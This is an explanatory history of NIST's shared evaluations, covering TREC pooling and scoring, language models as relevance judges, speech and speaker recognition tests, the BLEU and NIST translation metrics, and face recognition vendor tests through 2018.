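# NIST's evaluation tradition from TREC to face recognition, 1992 to 2020, and its influence on frontier model testing

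## How shared testing came to NIST and how TREC worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Since the late 1980s it has run tests in which many developers' systems attempt the same task on the same data and are scored by the same rule. Its main test series are the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) for search engines, a family of speech and translation tests, and the Face Recognition Vendor Test. In 2023 NIST became home to the US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

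NIST cannot license a product, ban it or fine its maker. In *TREC*, a slide talk from around 2010, NIST computer scientist Ellen Voorhees described the agency as "non-regulatory, non-defense", with about 3,000 employees and a mission of advancing measurement science and standards. Research groups entered its search tests voluntarily because NIST had data that they lacked.

### The common task method

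Shared testing grew out of harsh criticism of speech recognition research. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he wrote that speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from them. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Mark Liberman recalls in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary, that because of the letter, most American groups kept to very small speech problems or left the field for a decade or so.

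Fred Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972, continued the research in a way that answered Pierce's complaint. His group compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a fixed score that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and applied the same approach to whole laboratories. Every site used the same material and the same automatic metric, which for speech was chiefly the word error rate. This approach is called the common task method. It organises research around one shared task, shared data and one score computed by a neutral party.

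Shared testing began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", according to a talk abstract published by AAAS (2011), the American science association. Researchers complained that the constant scoring put them back in kindergarten. But newcomers could now enter a field cheaply, because someone else had defined the problem and paid for the data, and programme managers could show their superiors a small improvement every year. Liberman credits the method with decades of small gains that made speech recognition and translation usable without any single breakthrough. He has a stake in the method, since his university hosts the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies data for such tests.

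### From 1,400 abstracts to 750,000 documents

Search research had an older tradition. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, at Cranfield in England, built what may have been the first dataset for measuring search. Ian Soboroff's NIST slides, *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, give its size as 1,400 abstracts from aerospace engineering articles and 200 queries. Together with a record of which abstracts answer which query, these form a test collection, a set of documents, search requests and relevance judgments on which any search system can be scored.

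The test collections that followed Cranfield stayed small. The largest in common use before 1991 held about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, whose SMART system ranked documents by word statistics, tried to interest the online search service Dialog in his methods. Dialog held back because nobody had tried them on a large collection.

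In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a dataset of around a million documents. Wayne, who by then ran a text-processing programme called TIPSTER, passed the request to Donna Harman, a NIST researcher who had studied with Salton. She delivered about 750,000 documents, or two gigabytes of text. She also proposed that DARPA release the collection to everyone and pay for a workshop where groups could compare results on it. About 25 organisations took part in the first TREC, in Rockville, Maryland, in 1992.

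### One year of TREC

A TREC year begins in November, when researchers propose "tracks", each a separate search task with its own data. A programme committee chooses among them in December. Participants receive the documents around March and the topics in May or June. A topic is a written description of what somebody wants to know, more detailed than a typical search query. Each group runs its own system on its own machines, whereas developers in NIST's later face recognition tests handed over their software. By August, each group returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents per topic, a submission TREC calls a run. Groups have six to eight weeks, which leaves little time to adjust a system to the new topics.

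Someone then has to judge which documents are relevant, and reading 750,000 documents for each of fifty topics would take 37.5 million judgments. TREC avoids this by pooling, a method Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. NIST takes the top documents from each run, typically the first 100, removes duplicates, and gives the resulting pool to an assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic. The assessor reads every document in the pool, and all documents outside it count as not relevant. These judgments serve as ground truth, the answers treated as correct when a system is scored. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. Many of these contractors have been former intelligence analysts. NIST sends out the scores by October, and participants meet there in November to discuss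 them.

NIST called TREC a conference, although the economists at RTI called it a competition. NIST's term fits the goals in its *About TREC*, which include "an open forum for the exchange of research ideas". TREC told participants not to claim "being the best at TREC", especially in product marketing, and its home page carried a separate statement on product testing and advertising. NIST (2011) described the research as precompetitive, with results shared openly. The limits on advertising helped protect the candor that Rowe and colleagues found at the workshops, where participants discussed specific points of failure, which they thought uncommon even among academics. A company would have had good reason to stay away if rivals could print its bad scores in an advertisement.

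### How a ranking becomes a number

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. A longer list usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision combines the two. At each relevant document in the ranked list, evaluators calculate the precision of the list down to that point. They add these values and divide by the number of known relevant documents, so a relevant document the system never found contributes zero. Mean average precision, the mean of these scores over all topics, became TREC's standard score for ranked lists.

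Suppose the assessors know of four relevant documents and a system finds three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 5. The precision values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0) / 4 = 0.57. Now suppose the document at rank 2, which no assessor read, is also relevant. The system has then found four of five relevant documents, at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and its true score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.76. If the unknown fifth document is instead one that the system missed, the true score falls to 0.45.

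So a single score can be badly wrong, but TREC's defenders never relied much on single scores. In slides on the method, NIST replies to critics that its purpose is to compare systems and that its numbers are relative. Errors in the ground truth therefore matter only if they change how systems rank.

### Testing the test

People often disagree about which documents are relevant. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether TREC's rankings would have changed if other people had judged the documents. She had three sets of judgments for 48 topics. Choosing one of the three for each topic gives 3^48 possible answer keys, so she sampled 100,000 and ranked the systems under each (these figures come from a class blog post on the paper, *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013)). The judgments differed substantially, but the rankings correlated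 very highly. A strict or generous assessor shifts every system's score in the same direction, so the order mostly stays the same. Few people have repeated the exercise, and *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) points out that checking agreement costs about as much as the original judging.

Soboroff was surprised by Voorhees's result, and in 2001 he, Charles Nicholas and Patrick Cahan tested an extreme case by marking documents from the pool as relevant at random. The best systems then looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell explained why in 2003. In one year's TREC, a relevant document had appeared in 11 systems' results on average and a nonrelevant one in 3, so random marking within the pool mostly rewarded a system for resembling the others. Excellent and terrible systems both find documents that the others miss, so they looked alike. Rankings can therefore remain stable when readers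 honestly disagree about relevance, but become unreliable when the relevance judgments reflect what the systems tend to return.

A related risk is that pools miss relevant documents. In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel examined TREC's results and found that the relative performance of systems looked reliable, but that many relevant documents had probably never entered the pools, so the recall figures were too high. That was tolerable for collections of newspaper size, but as collections grew, a pool of constant depth covered an ever smaller part of them. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (2007), Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues found that pools too small for their collection favour relevant documents containing the words of the topic's title. Most systems match words, so they retrieve those documents. A later system that finds relevant documents with different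 wording gets no credit for them.

Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, distinguish this bias from sparseness, where assessors have found too few of the relevant documents. To measure both effects, TREC's 2006 track for very large collections had assessors judge a deep random sample alongside the usual pool. The damage is mainly to later reuse of the test collection, because assessors read the top documents from systems that contributed to the pool but not those from a system built five years later.

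The number of topics also matters, because some topics favor one system over another and a different fifty might reverse a close result. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, compared pairs of systems over many sets of topics and counted how often a set contradicted the majority result. They concluded that an experiment needs at least 25 topics and that 50 is better. The choice of score also made a large difference, with precision over the first 30 documents having about twice the error rate of average precision. Precision over the first 10, which is closer to what a web user sees, needs many more than 50 topics or a very large gap between the systems. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, computed error rates directly for sets of up to 25 topics, extrapolated to larger sets, and found higher rates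 than they had expected. Fifty topics are enough to separate a good method from a poor one, but detecting the small improvements reported in most research papers takes far more. NIST returned to this problem for language models in its document AI 800-3.

### Did search get twice as good?

NIST claims that retrieval effectiveness "approximately doubled" in TREC's first six years. Scores from successive years cannot show this, because the topics changed each time. A 1997 analysis by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who worked on the SMART retrieval system, provides better evidence. They ran each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection and found that most systems had improved significantly. Their own system gained 20 to 25% a year on average.

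Those figures do not quite fit together. A gain of 20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.5 over five years, and 25% to about 3, so either SMART improved faster than the field or the doubling is a cautious round number. The later versions' scores may be too high, because by 1997 everybody had had the 1992 topics and answers for years and could have tuned to them. They may also be too low, because the later versions could retrieve good documents that nobody had judged and lose credit for them. A large improvement on this kind of task seems well supported, but the exact factor of two is harder to defend. Doubling the score also does not mean that people found things in half the time.

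The evidence for TREC's economic benefit is weaker still. Rowe and colleagues asked researchers how much TREC had been worth to them, compared with never having had it. They received 404 responses and based their estimate on the 93 from the United States. Those answers added up to $105 million in benefits, or $153 million when extrapolated to organisations that had not replied. TREC cost about $30 million between 1991 and 2009. After discounting at 7% a year, the estimated return was $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar.

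NIST paid for the study, and 91 of the 93 had used TREC's test collections, so most were satisfied users estimating the value of something they had received almost free. But the American company respondents worked for firms with 58% of the industry's research spending, so the sample covers more of the industry than its size suggests. The estimate that TREC had saved American web users up to 3.15 billion hours deserves less weight, because it depends on researchers' guesses about how much faster search had become in ten years and what share of that was due to TREC, which they put at 32%. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving the field, but told the RTI team that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind the companies' own.

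### Teaching to the test

Any single score encourages people to optimize for it. A system can improve its score on TREC's newspaper articles and carefully written topics through tricks that don't help a person who types two words and then changes their mind. Voorhees herself acknowledges in *The Evolution of Cranfield* that the method drew fierce criticism from the start. *Thinking about IR Evaluation*, a 2008 post on the search blog The Noisy Channel, reports a common criticism that Cranfield-style tests measure the wrong thing because they leave out the user.

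Voorhees replied that the critics were right to want tests with real interaction but naive about what such tests would require, as the same blog paraphrased her in *Ellen Voorhees defends Cranfield* (2008). The blogger, who sided with the critics, conceded that they had not produced a task that anyone could evaluate efficiently. TREC's other protection was to keep changing the task, which made it harder to rely on tricks learned on an old one. It dropped its original search task as a main event in 2000, and by 2020 it had built around 200 test collections, by NIST's count in *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*. One track from 2019 penalised wrong or deceptive health information more heavily than pages that were merely off topic, which the original scoring could not do. Changing the task did not settle whether a better score meant a better search for the user, and TREC never had an inexpensive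 way to find out.

### Language models as assessors

Human assessors are slow and expensive, while large language models (LLMs) can label documents for relevance continuously. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether LLMs could replace assessors. Soboroff, writing in his own name and not for NIST, argues against it.

Soboroff's main argument is that a test of this kind can't show a system to be better than whoever wrote the answer key. The key gets a perfect score against itself, so a system that improves on it must disagree with it somewhere, and each disagreement counts as an error. Human assessors set the limit at human performance, which was the goal for most of the field's history anyway. If a model does the judging instead, a better model released the next year will be marked wrong wherever it improves on the first. Using a model as assessor is also circular, because developers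 build the same models into the search systems under test. Soboroff asks why, if a model really were the best available judge of relevance, it shouldn't be used as the search engine.

The case for using models as judges relies on Voorhees's earlier defence that individual labels may differ as long as the ranking of systems holds. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.8 and higher between human and model judging, using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Researchers often treat rankings with a tau of 0.9 as practically equivalent. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), model judgments gave similar system rankings under several common retrieval measures, but not under precision or recall over the first ten documents.

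TREC's 2025 results partly support both sides. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of LLMs with NIST assessors in judging systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them. The assessors covered 22 of the 105 requests. The LLM and human rankings agreed closely over whole runs but less consistently on individual requests. Agreement on individual documents was poor. The closest model gave the same grade as the human, on a five-point scale, 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that checked whether cited documents supported the written answers was also more lenient than the assessors, giving the top run a precision of 0.95 compared with their 0.84.

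The circularity Soboroff described was present here. Some entrants wrote their answers with GPT-4.1, and the organisers' baseline reordered documents with a Qwen3 model. GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model were also among the judges. The close agreement over whole runs suggests that this did little harm to the ranking of these systems. It does not address his worry about a system better than its judges, because such a system would appear mediocre in the comparison.

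Automatic and human rankings agreed less closely in another 2025 track, on helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.678 between the two rankings of 33 runs, which means that they ordered about one in six pairs of runs differently. A developer could not rely on the automatic rankings to tell whether a new version of a system is better than the previous one.

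Soboroff allows an exception for a model that has more information about the right answers than the systems it scores, for instance from training on human judgments of the same topics. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) takes this approach, using a separate small classifier for each topic. NIST did something similar in a 2025 track where systems had to predict which language models could answer a given question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned to pool the models' answers and have NIST assessors label them, as TREC had done with documents since 1992. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded every model's response against them.

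## Tests of speech recognition, speaker recognition and machine translation

Speech recognition is easier to score than search, because people who transcribe the same recording mostly write down the same words. IARPA (2011), the research agency of the US intelligence services, reproduced a NIST chart that shows human transcribers' error rates of 2 to 4%. NIST could therefore prepare one careful transcript of each recording and have a computer compare every system's output with it. Speaker recognition and translation, which NIST began testing in 1996 and 2001, were harder to score with a single number, and the choice of formula could change which systems scored well.

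### Word error rate and a series of harder tasks

The usual score for speech is the word error rate. Software lines up a system's transcript with the reference transcript and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (words nobody said). It adds them up and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "the meeting starts at nine" and the system writes "the meeting started at nine thirty", it has made one substitution and one insertion for five spoken words, an error rate of 40%. Insertions can push the rate of a very bad system above 100%. On telephone conversations in March 2000, NIST (2000) measured 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions for the University of Cambridge's recogniser. Its total of 25.4% was the best result for a single system in the test, and the worst was 49.1%.

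The first tests, in the late 1980s, were much easier. People read prepared sentences aloud, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. As recognisers improved, DARPA and NIST moved to vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words, and added background noise and different microphones. An earlier version of NIST's chart, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, also includes ATIS, in which people asked about air travel in their own words. Tests on broadcast news, which included music and telephone interviews, followed in 1996. In the Switchboard recordings of telephone calls, people talked to each other and made no effort to speak clearly for a machine.

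*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on English broadcast news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. Part of this fall probably came from easier recordings. *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track* (Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees) gives one recogniser's error rate as 24.7% on the 1997 test recordings and 23.4% on the 1998 ones. An unchanged system would thus have seemed to improve by about 1.3 points, nearly half of the reported gain.

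NIST also made the task harder by limiting computing time. Some recognisers took more than 150 times the length of a recording to process it. In 1998 NIST added a test that allowed at most ten times the recording's length. The lowest error rate in that test was 16.1%, about the same as the previous year's lowest without a limit.

According to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), the broadcast series ended in 1999 and the telephone series in 2001, when the best systems still made several times as many errors as human transcribers. The next series, Rich Transcription, started in 2002 and added the task of working out who spoke when. It gradually shifted to meetings, and the last round that NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists is from 2009. OpenSAT, a later series on speech in difficult acoustic conditions, had a pilot in 2017 and full tests in 2019 and 2020.

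Replacing the task kept the tests useful for research, but the error rate jumped whenever a new task began, so no single curve could show thirty years of progress. Good scores on one task also did not guarantee good performance on another. In 2021, when word error rate was still the standard measure, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google noted in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that systems with impressive benchmark results struggled in other uses.

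### When errors do little harm

From 1997, a TREC track tested whether a transcript with a quarter of its words wrong was still good enough for a search engine. Systems transcribed radio and television news and then searched the transcripts for stories on a topic. Each search engine also had to run on human transcripts of the same broadcasts and on transcripts from a recogniser that NIST supplied, so that the organisers could separate the effect of recognition errors from the quality of the search.

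In the first year, each of 47 topics had one correct story among 1,451. The University of Massachusetts's search engine ranked the correct story first for 78.7% of topics with human transcripts and 76.6% with transcripts from a partner's speech recogniser, a difference of one topic. The figure fell to 63.8% with the supplied transcripts, in which half the words were wrong. Participants agreed that the collection was far too small to expose real problems.

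By 1999 the collection had grown to 21,754 stories from 557 hours of broadcasts. AT&T's system had the best mean average precision on human transcripts, 0.5598. It scored 0.5539 on the output of a recogniser with a 27.5% word error rate. NIST then had four search engines run on many recognisers' transcripts and found that a rise of ten percentage points in word error rate lowered mean average precision by only about 0.016 on average.

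Garofolo and colleagues suggest that repetition protects the search from recognition errors. A news story about an air crash uses its important words several times, and the recogniser needs to get only some of them right. However, the comparison with human transcripts makes the recognisers look slightly better than they were, because those transcripts were television captions and quick commercial transcriptions, with error rates of roughly 14.5% and 7.5% respectively. The systems were also told where each story began and ended. Without that information the best scores were around 0.43, although those runs also had to deal with advertisements and lost points for returning the same story twice.

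Word error rate counts every word equally, but some words matter more than others in search. In 1998 NIST tried counting only errors in the names of people, places and organisations in the stories. This measure correlated slightly better with search performance than word error rate did (0.91 compared with 0.87), but the comparison included only four search engines. The track ended in 2000. Its organisers thought the problem might almost be called solved, but warned that answering questions from speech would be different, since a single wrongly transcribed word could ruin the answer.

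### Speaker recognition and the price of an error

Speaker recognition means determining whose voice is on a recording. NIST has tested it every year or two since 1996 (Martin, 2012, *The NIST speaker recognition evaluations*). A test consists of many trials, and in each one the system gets a sample of one person's speech and a separate recording, and must decide whether that person is speaking in the recording. It answers yes or no and gives a score, with higher numbers for a more likely match. It must judge each trial separately, without using the other test recordings.

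A system can reject a true match, which is a miss, or accept a false one, which is a false alarm. (NIST's face recognition reports call these false non-matches and false matches.) Developers can always reduce one kind of error by changing the threshold score for a match, but this increases the other kind. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, a 1997 paper by Martin, Doddington and colleagues, argued that a single number therefore cannot describe such a system. It proposed the detection error tradeoff curve, which plots the miss rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

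Engineers already had a similar graph, the ROC curve, but on its ordinary scales the curves of good systems crowd together in one corner. The new curve spreads them out by plotting each error rate as a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. Rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% then lie at about 1.3, 2.3 and 3.1, so they are nearly evenly spaced. If a system's scores for matches and for non-matches both follow normal distributions, its curve is a straight line.

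NIST still wanted systems to commit to a threshold, because choosing one is part of building a usable detector. It scored their yes-or-no answers with a detection cost:

Cost = miss cost × miss rate × share of true matches + false-alarm cost × false-alarm rate × share of non-matches

NIST divides the result by the cost of always giving the same answer, whichever answer has the lower cost. With the settings NIST used, that answer is "no", so a normalised cost of 1 means that the system is no more useful than rejecting everyone.

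For years NIST set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the share of true matches at 1%. For the main test in 2010, NIST (2010) made both costs 1 and reduced the share to 0.1%. Here is what that does to a system that misses 10% of true matches and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest:

| | Older settings | 2010 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from misses | 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0100 | 1 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |
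| Cost from false alarms | 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 1 × 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999 |
| Cost of rejecting everyone | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Normalised cost | 0.20 | 10.1 |

This system is useful under the older settings, but under the new ones it is ten times worse than rejecting everyone. In 100,000 trials with 100 true matches, it would miss 10 matches and raise 999 false alarms, a total of 1,009 errors. Rejecting everyone would produce 100 errors.

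The system is the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from assumptions about its use. A false alarm may be a small nuisance when someone can easily check it, but ruinous when analysts are searching a huge number of calls for one voice. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) identifies very low false-alarm rates as the range that matters for intelligence work. The assumed share of true matches was 0.1%, but the actual share in NIST's data was about 2.3% in one of the 2010 conditions.

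A cost of 10 partly reflects a badly chosen threshold, since a developer who knew the new settings would set a higher one. NIST therefore also reports the cost the system would have had with the best threshold, and the gap between the two figures measures how much the developer's choice added. Developers did respond to the change, and Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, found lower false-alarm rates in many systems.

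Rare errors are hard to measure. George Doddington, one of the inventors of the tradeoff curve, had a rule of thumb called the rule of 30. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs to see at least 30 errors. The number of rare, independent errors typically varies by about its square root, which for 30 errors is 5.5, or 18% of 30. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.64 times as far in each direction, or about 30%.

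Martin and Greenberg (2010) calculated in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* that reaching Doddington's minimum of 30 errors takes about 30,000 non-matching trials at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.01%, it takes 300,000. NIST offered an extended test that paired speakers in every possible way, which raised the number of trials from 570,000 in the ordinary test to 6.45 million. Because the same voices appear in many trials, the trials are not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than Doddington's rule suggests. Matching trials were much scarcer than non-matching ones. One condition had only 290, so a system that missed 10% of them would make 29 errors, one short of the minimum.

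The 2010 speaker recognition test drew 58 research sites from five continents, a record at the time. *NIST Evaluations*, an overview by the Linguistic Data Consortium, treats speaker recognition as a continuing series.

### A cheap score for translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so counting differences from a single reference translation would penalise some good ones. In NIST's translation tests, people rated each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the original meaning it kept. But Doddington (2002) complained in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that human ratings took too long to guide everyday research. Developers change their systems daily and need to know quickly whether a change helped.

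In July 2001, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM presented an alternative in *BLEU*. Their method compares a machine's translation with several human ones by counting the word sequences they share. It starts with precision, here the share of the machine's words that also occur in a reference translation. Plain precision is easy to cheat, because a "translation" consisting of "the" seven times scores 7/7 if the references contain "the". BLEU therefore counts a word no more times than it occurs in the single reference that uses it most. If that limit is two for "the", the score is 2/7.

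The same calculation is then done for sequences of two, three and four words, which reward correct word order. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, work through a sentence from NIST's 2005 test about a prisoner being put on a plane to Miami. The machine's version has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. Of these, 15 match, along with 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

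(0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

The last step penalizes short translations, since a system could otherwise get high precision by translating only the easy words. If the output has c words, the reference closest in length has r, and c is smaller than r, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). One of the references for the Miami sentence also has 18 words, so there is no penalty. A 15-word version would keep 82% of its score. In practice, BLEU pools the counts for a whole test set because scores for single sentences are erratic.

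A BLEU score means little on its own because it depends on the number of reference translations. In the IBM study, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references but 0.26 against two. Like TREC's scores, BLEU scores were meant for comparing systems under the same conditions. In IBM's first trial, BLEU ranked three machine systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did.

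DARPA asked NIST to build a scoring tool on this basis. Doddington's version, the NIST score, gives more weight to rarer word sequences because they are more informative. It averages the counts arithmetically, so a lack of long matches lowers the score less than it does in BLEU. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) also describes its length penalty as gentler than BLEU's. The NIST score keeps a figure such as "$1,234.56" as one word, whereas BLEU split it into six.

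### The 2005 conflict

NIST continued to have people judge translations alongside the automatic scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared seven Arabic-English entries from 2005, and the one that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when the judges' top choice was excluded.

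That entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among the machine's suggested phrases and edited the result. Callison-Burch had also written the system description for it, so he had a stake in how it was judged. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that BLEU misranks ordinary competitors, but good evidence that it can undervalue a translation produced in a different way.

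In a second experiment, without human editing, the three researchers compared French-to-English translations by Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, and two statistical systems. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the available data to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran much better than its score indicated. The statistical systems had been trained on the same collection of European Parliament proceedings that supplied the test sentences, which probably helped them match the wording of the reference translations.

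This can happen because of how BLEU is calculated. It gives no credit for a synonym missing from the references, and it penalizes the loss of a crucial word no more than the loss of "of". It also barely accounts for the order of the matching pieces. The Miami sentence can be cut into eight pieces and arranged in 40,320 ways without lowering its score, and almost all of the results are nonsense.

Even so, Callison-Burch and colleagues wanted to keep BLEU for tracking changes to one system, tuning its settings and comparing systems of similar design. This seems right, because BLEU agreed fairly well with human judgments of similar systems, and no panel of judges could rate every day's experiments. But it was a poor guide to whether a new approach was better than the old one, and someone who relied on it alone could have abandoned a good idea. The 2005 conflict came to light only because NIST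 was still paying for human judgments.

NIST responded to such doubts by testing the scores themselves. In 2008 it started MetricsMATR, a challenge to find better translation metrics. Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008) entered a method, described in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology*, that draws on software for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Academic researchers had started their own annual translation test, WMT, in 2005. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, reports that 10 to 15 groups took part each year and that the organisers gave newcomers a working translation system to start from.

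## Tests of face recognition from FERET to the 2019 demographic report

Face recognition software converts each picture to a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets the minimum score that counts as a match. As in speaker recognition, raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. NIST's face tests call these errors false matches and false non-matches, respectively.

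NIST tests face recognition systems on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a passport, and the system compares a new picture with one stored picture. In one-to-many identification, the system compares a picture with a whole database. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, sum up identification as the question "do we know this face?" In most real uses, the person is sometimes not in the database, and the right answer is then no.

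### From open research to sealed tests

The tests began in September 1993 with FERET, a DARPA programme that collected face pictures and tested research algorithms on them. In less than four years the test sets grew from a few hundred images to 3,000 and the software became fully automatic, as Jackson reports in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*. Companies then began to sell face recognition, and the first Face Recognition Vendor Test evaluated their systems in 2000. The second, in 2002, used visa photographs from the State Department, and one experiment searched a database of 37,437 people.

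In 2006 NIST began requiring participants to send in executable programs, which it ran on its own servers without an internet connection, according to *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009). The programs ran on sequestered data, which the tester holds and developers never see. NIST had earlier released a large set of practice pictures. "The challenge was the homework. The evaluation was the exam," Jonathon Phillips, who managed the tests, told Jackson. NIST made sure that nobody in the practice pictures also appeared in the test.

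NIST tested face searches again in 2010 and 2013, on databases of up to 1.6 million people. In February 2017 it opened a continuous test of one-to-one algorithms. Developers could submit a new version at any time, but no more than once every four months, and NIST posted the results within weeks. It later began testing searches continuously too, and by early 2020 it was updating those results about once a month (NIST 2020). Each score reveals a little about a hidden test set, because developers can keep whichever changes raise their score, and the four-month limit slows that process.

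Developers now submit compiled libraries that fit an interface NIST has specified, so NIST can run the software without learning how it works. This protects the trade secrets of the participants, most of which are companies. Participants have to accept that NIST will publish their results by name. TREC had discouraged participants from advertising their scores, whereas the face tests rank suppliers publicly.

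### Whose faces

Most of the pictures come from government files. The main collection in the 2018 test held 26.6 million photographs that American police had taken of 12.3 million people after arrests. In March 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected in Slate that NIST was testing commercial software on pictures of visa applicants, arrested people and exploited children, none of whom had consented. NIST answered that other agencies had collected the pictures for their own work. It added that the images of exploited children had never left the Department of Homeland Security, and that its use of other agencies' data complied with the rules on human subjects research.

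That reply addresses whether the use was lawful, but the people in the pictures still have no say, and someone under arrest can hardly refuse to be photographed. The scientific reason for using such files is strong, however. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists earlier studies with laboratory volunteers, one of which had 363 participants, enough to form about 66,000 different pairs of people. By Doddington's rule of 30, measuring a false-match rate of one in 100,000 takes about three million comparisons between different people. Recruiting enough consenting people for that is possible, but it would cost far more than borrowing a police database.

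### How far the errors fell

NIST's longest record for verification is of the false rejection rate, which NIST later called the false non-match rate, at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000.

| Year | False rejections | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | FERET |
| 1997 | 54% | FERET, same test set |
| 2002 | 20% | Visa photographs, 75 pixels between the eyes |
| 2006 | 1% | Studio-quality photographs, 400 pixels between the eyes |

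Only the first two rows are directly comparable, though the 1993 figure comes from a later reconstruction of an early method that needed someone to mark the eyes. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) attributes the improvement after 2002 to better algorithms, cameras and correction for lighting. The 1% figure comes from the best entries, and some of the 13 groups did no better than the 2002 field, as Phillips cautioned in Live Science's *Feds*.

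The record for searches is cleaner, because NIST repeated its 2013 test exactly in 2018, with the same 1.6 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, also known as NISTIR 8238, report results for 127 algorithms. These are the failure rates of the best algorithm in each year:

| Failure | 2013 | 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19 times |
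| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18 times |
| Right person missed at a threshold that allows false alarms in 1 of 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6 times |

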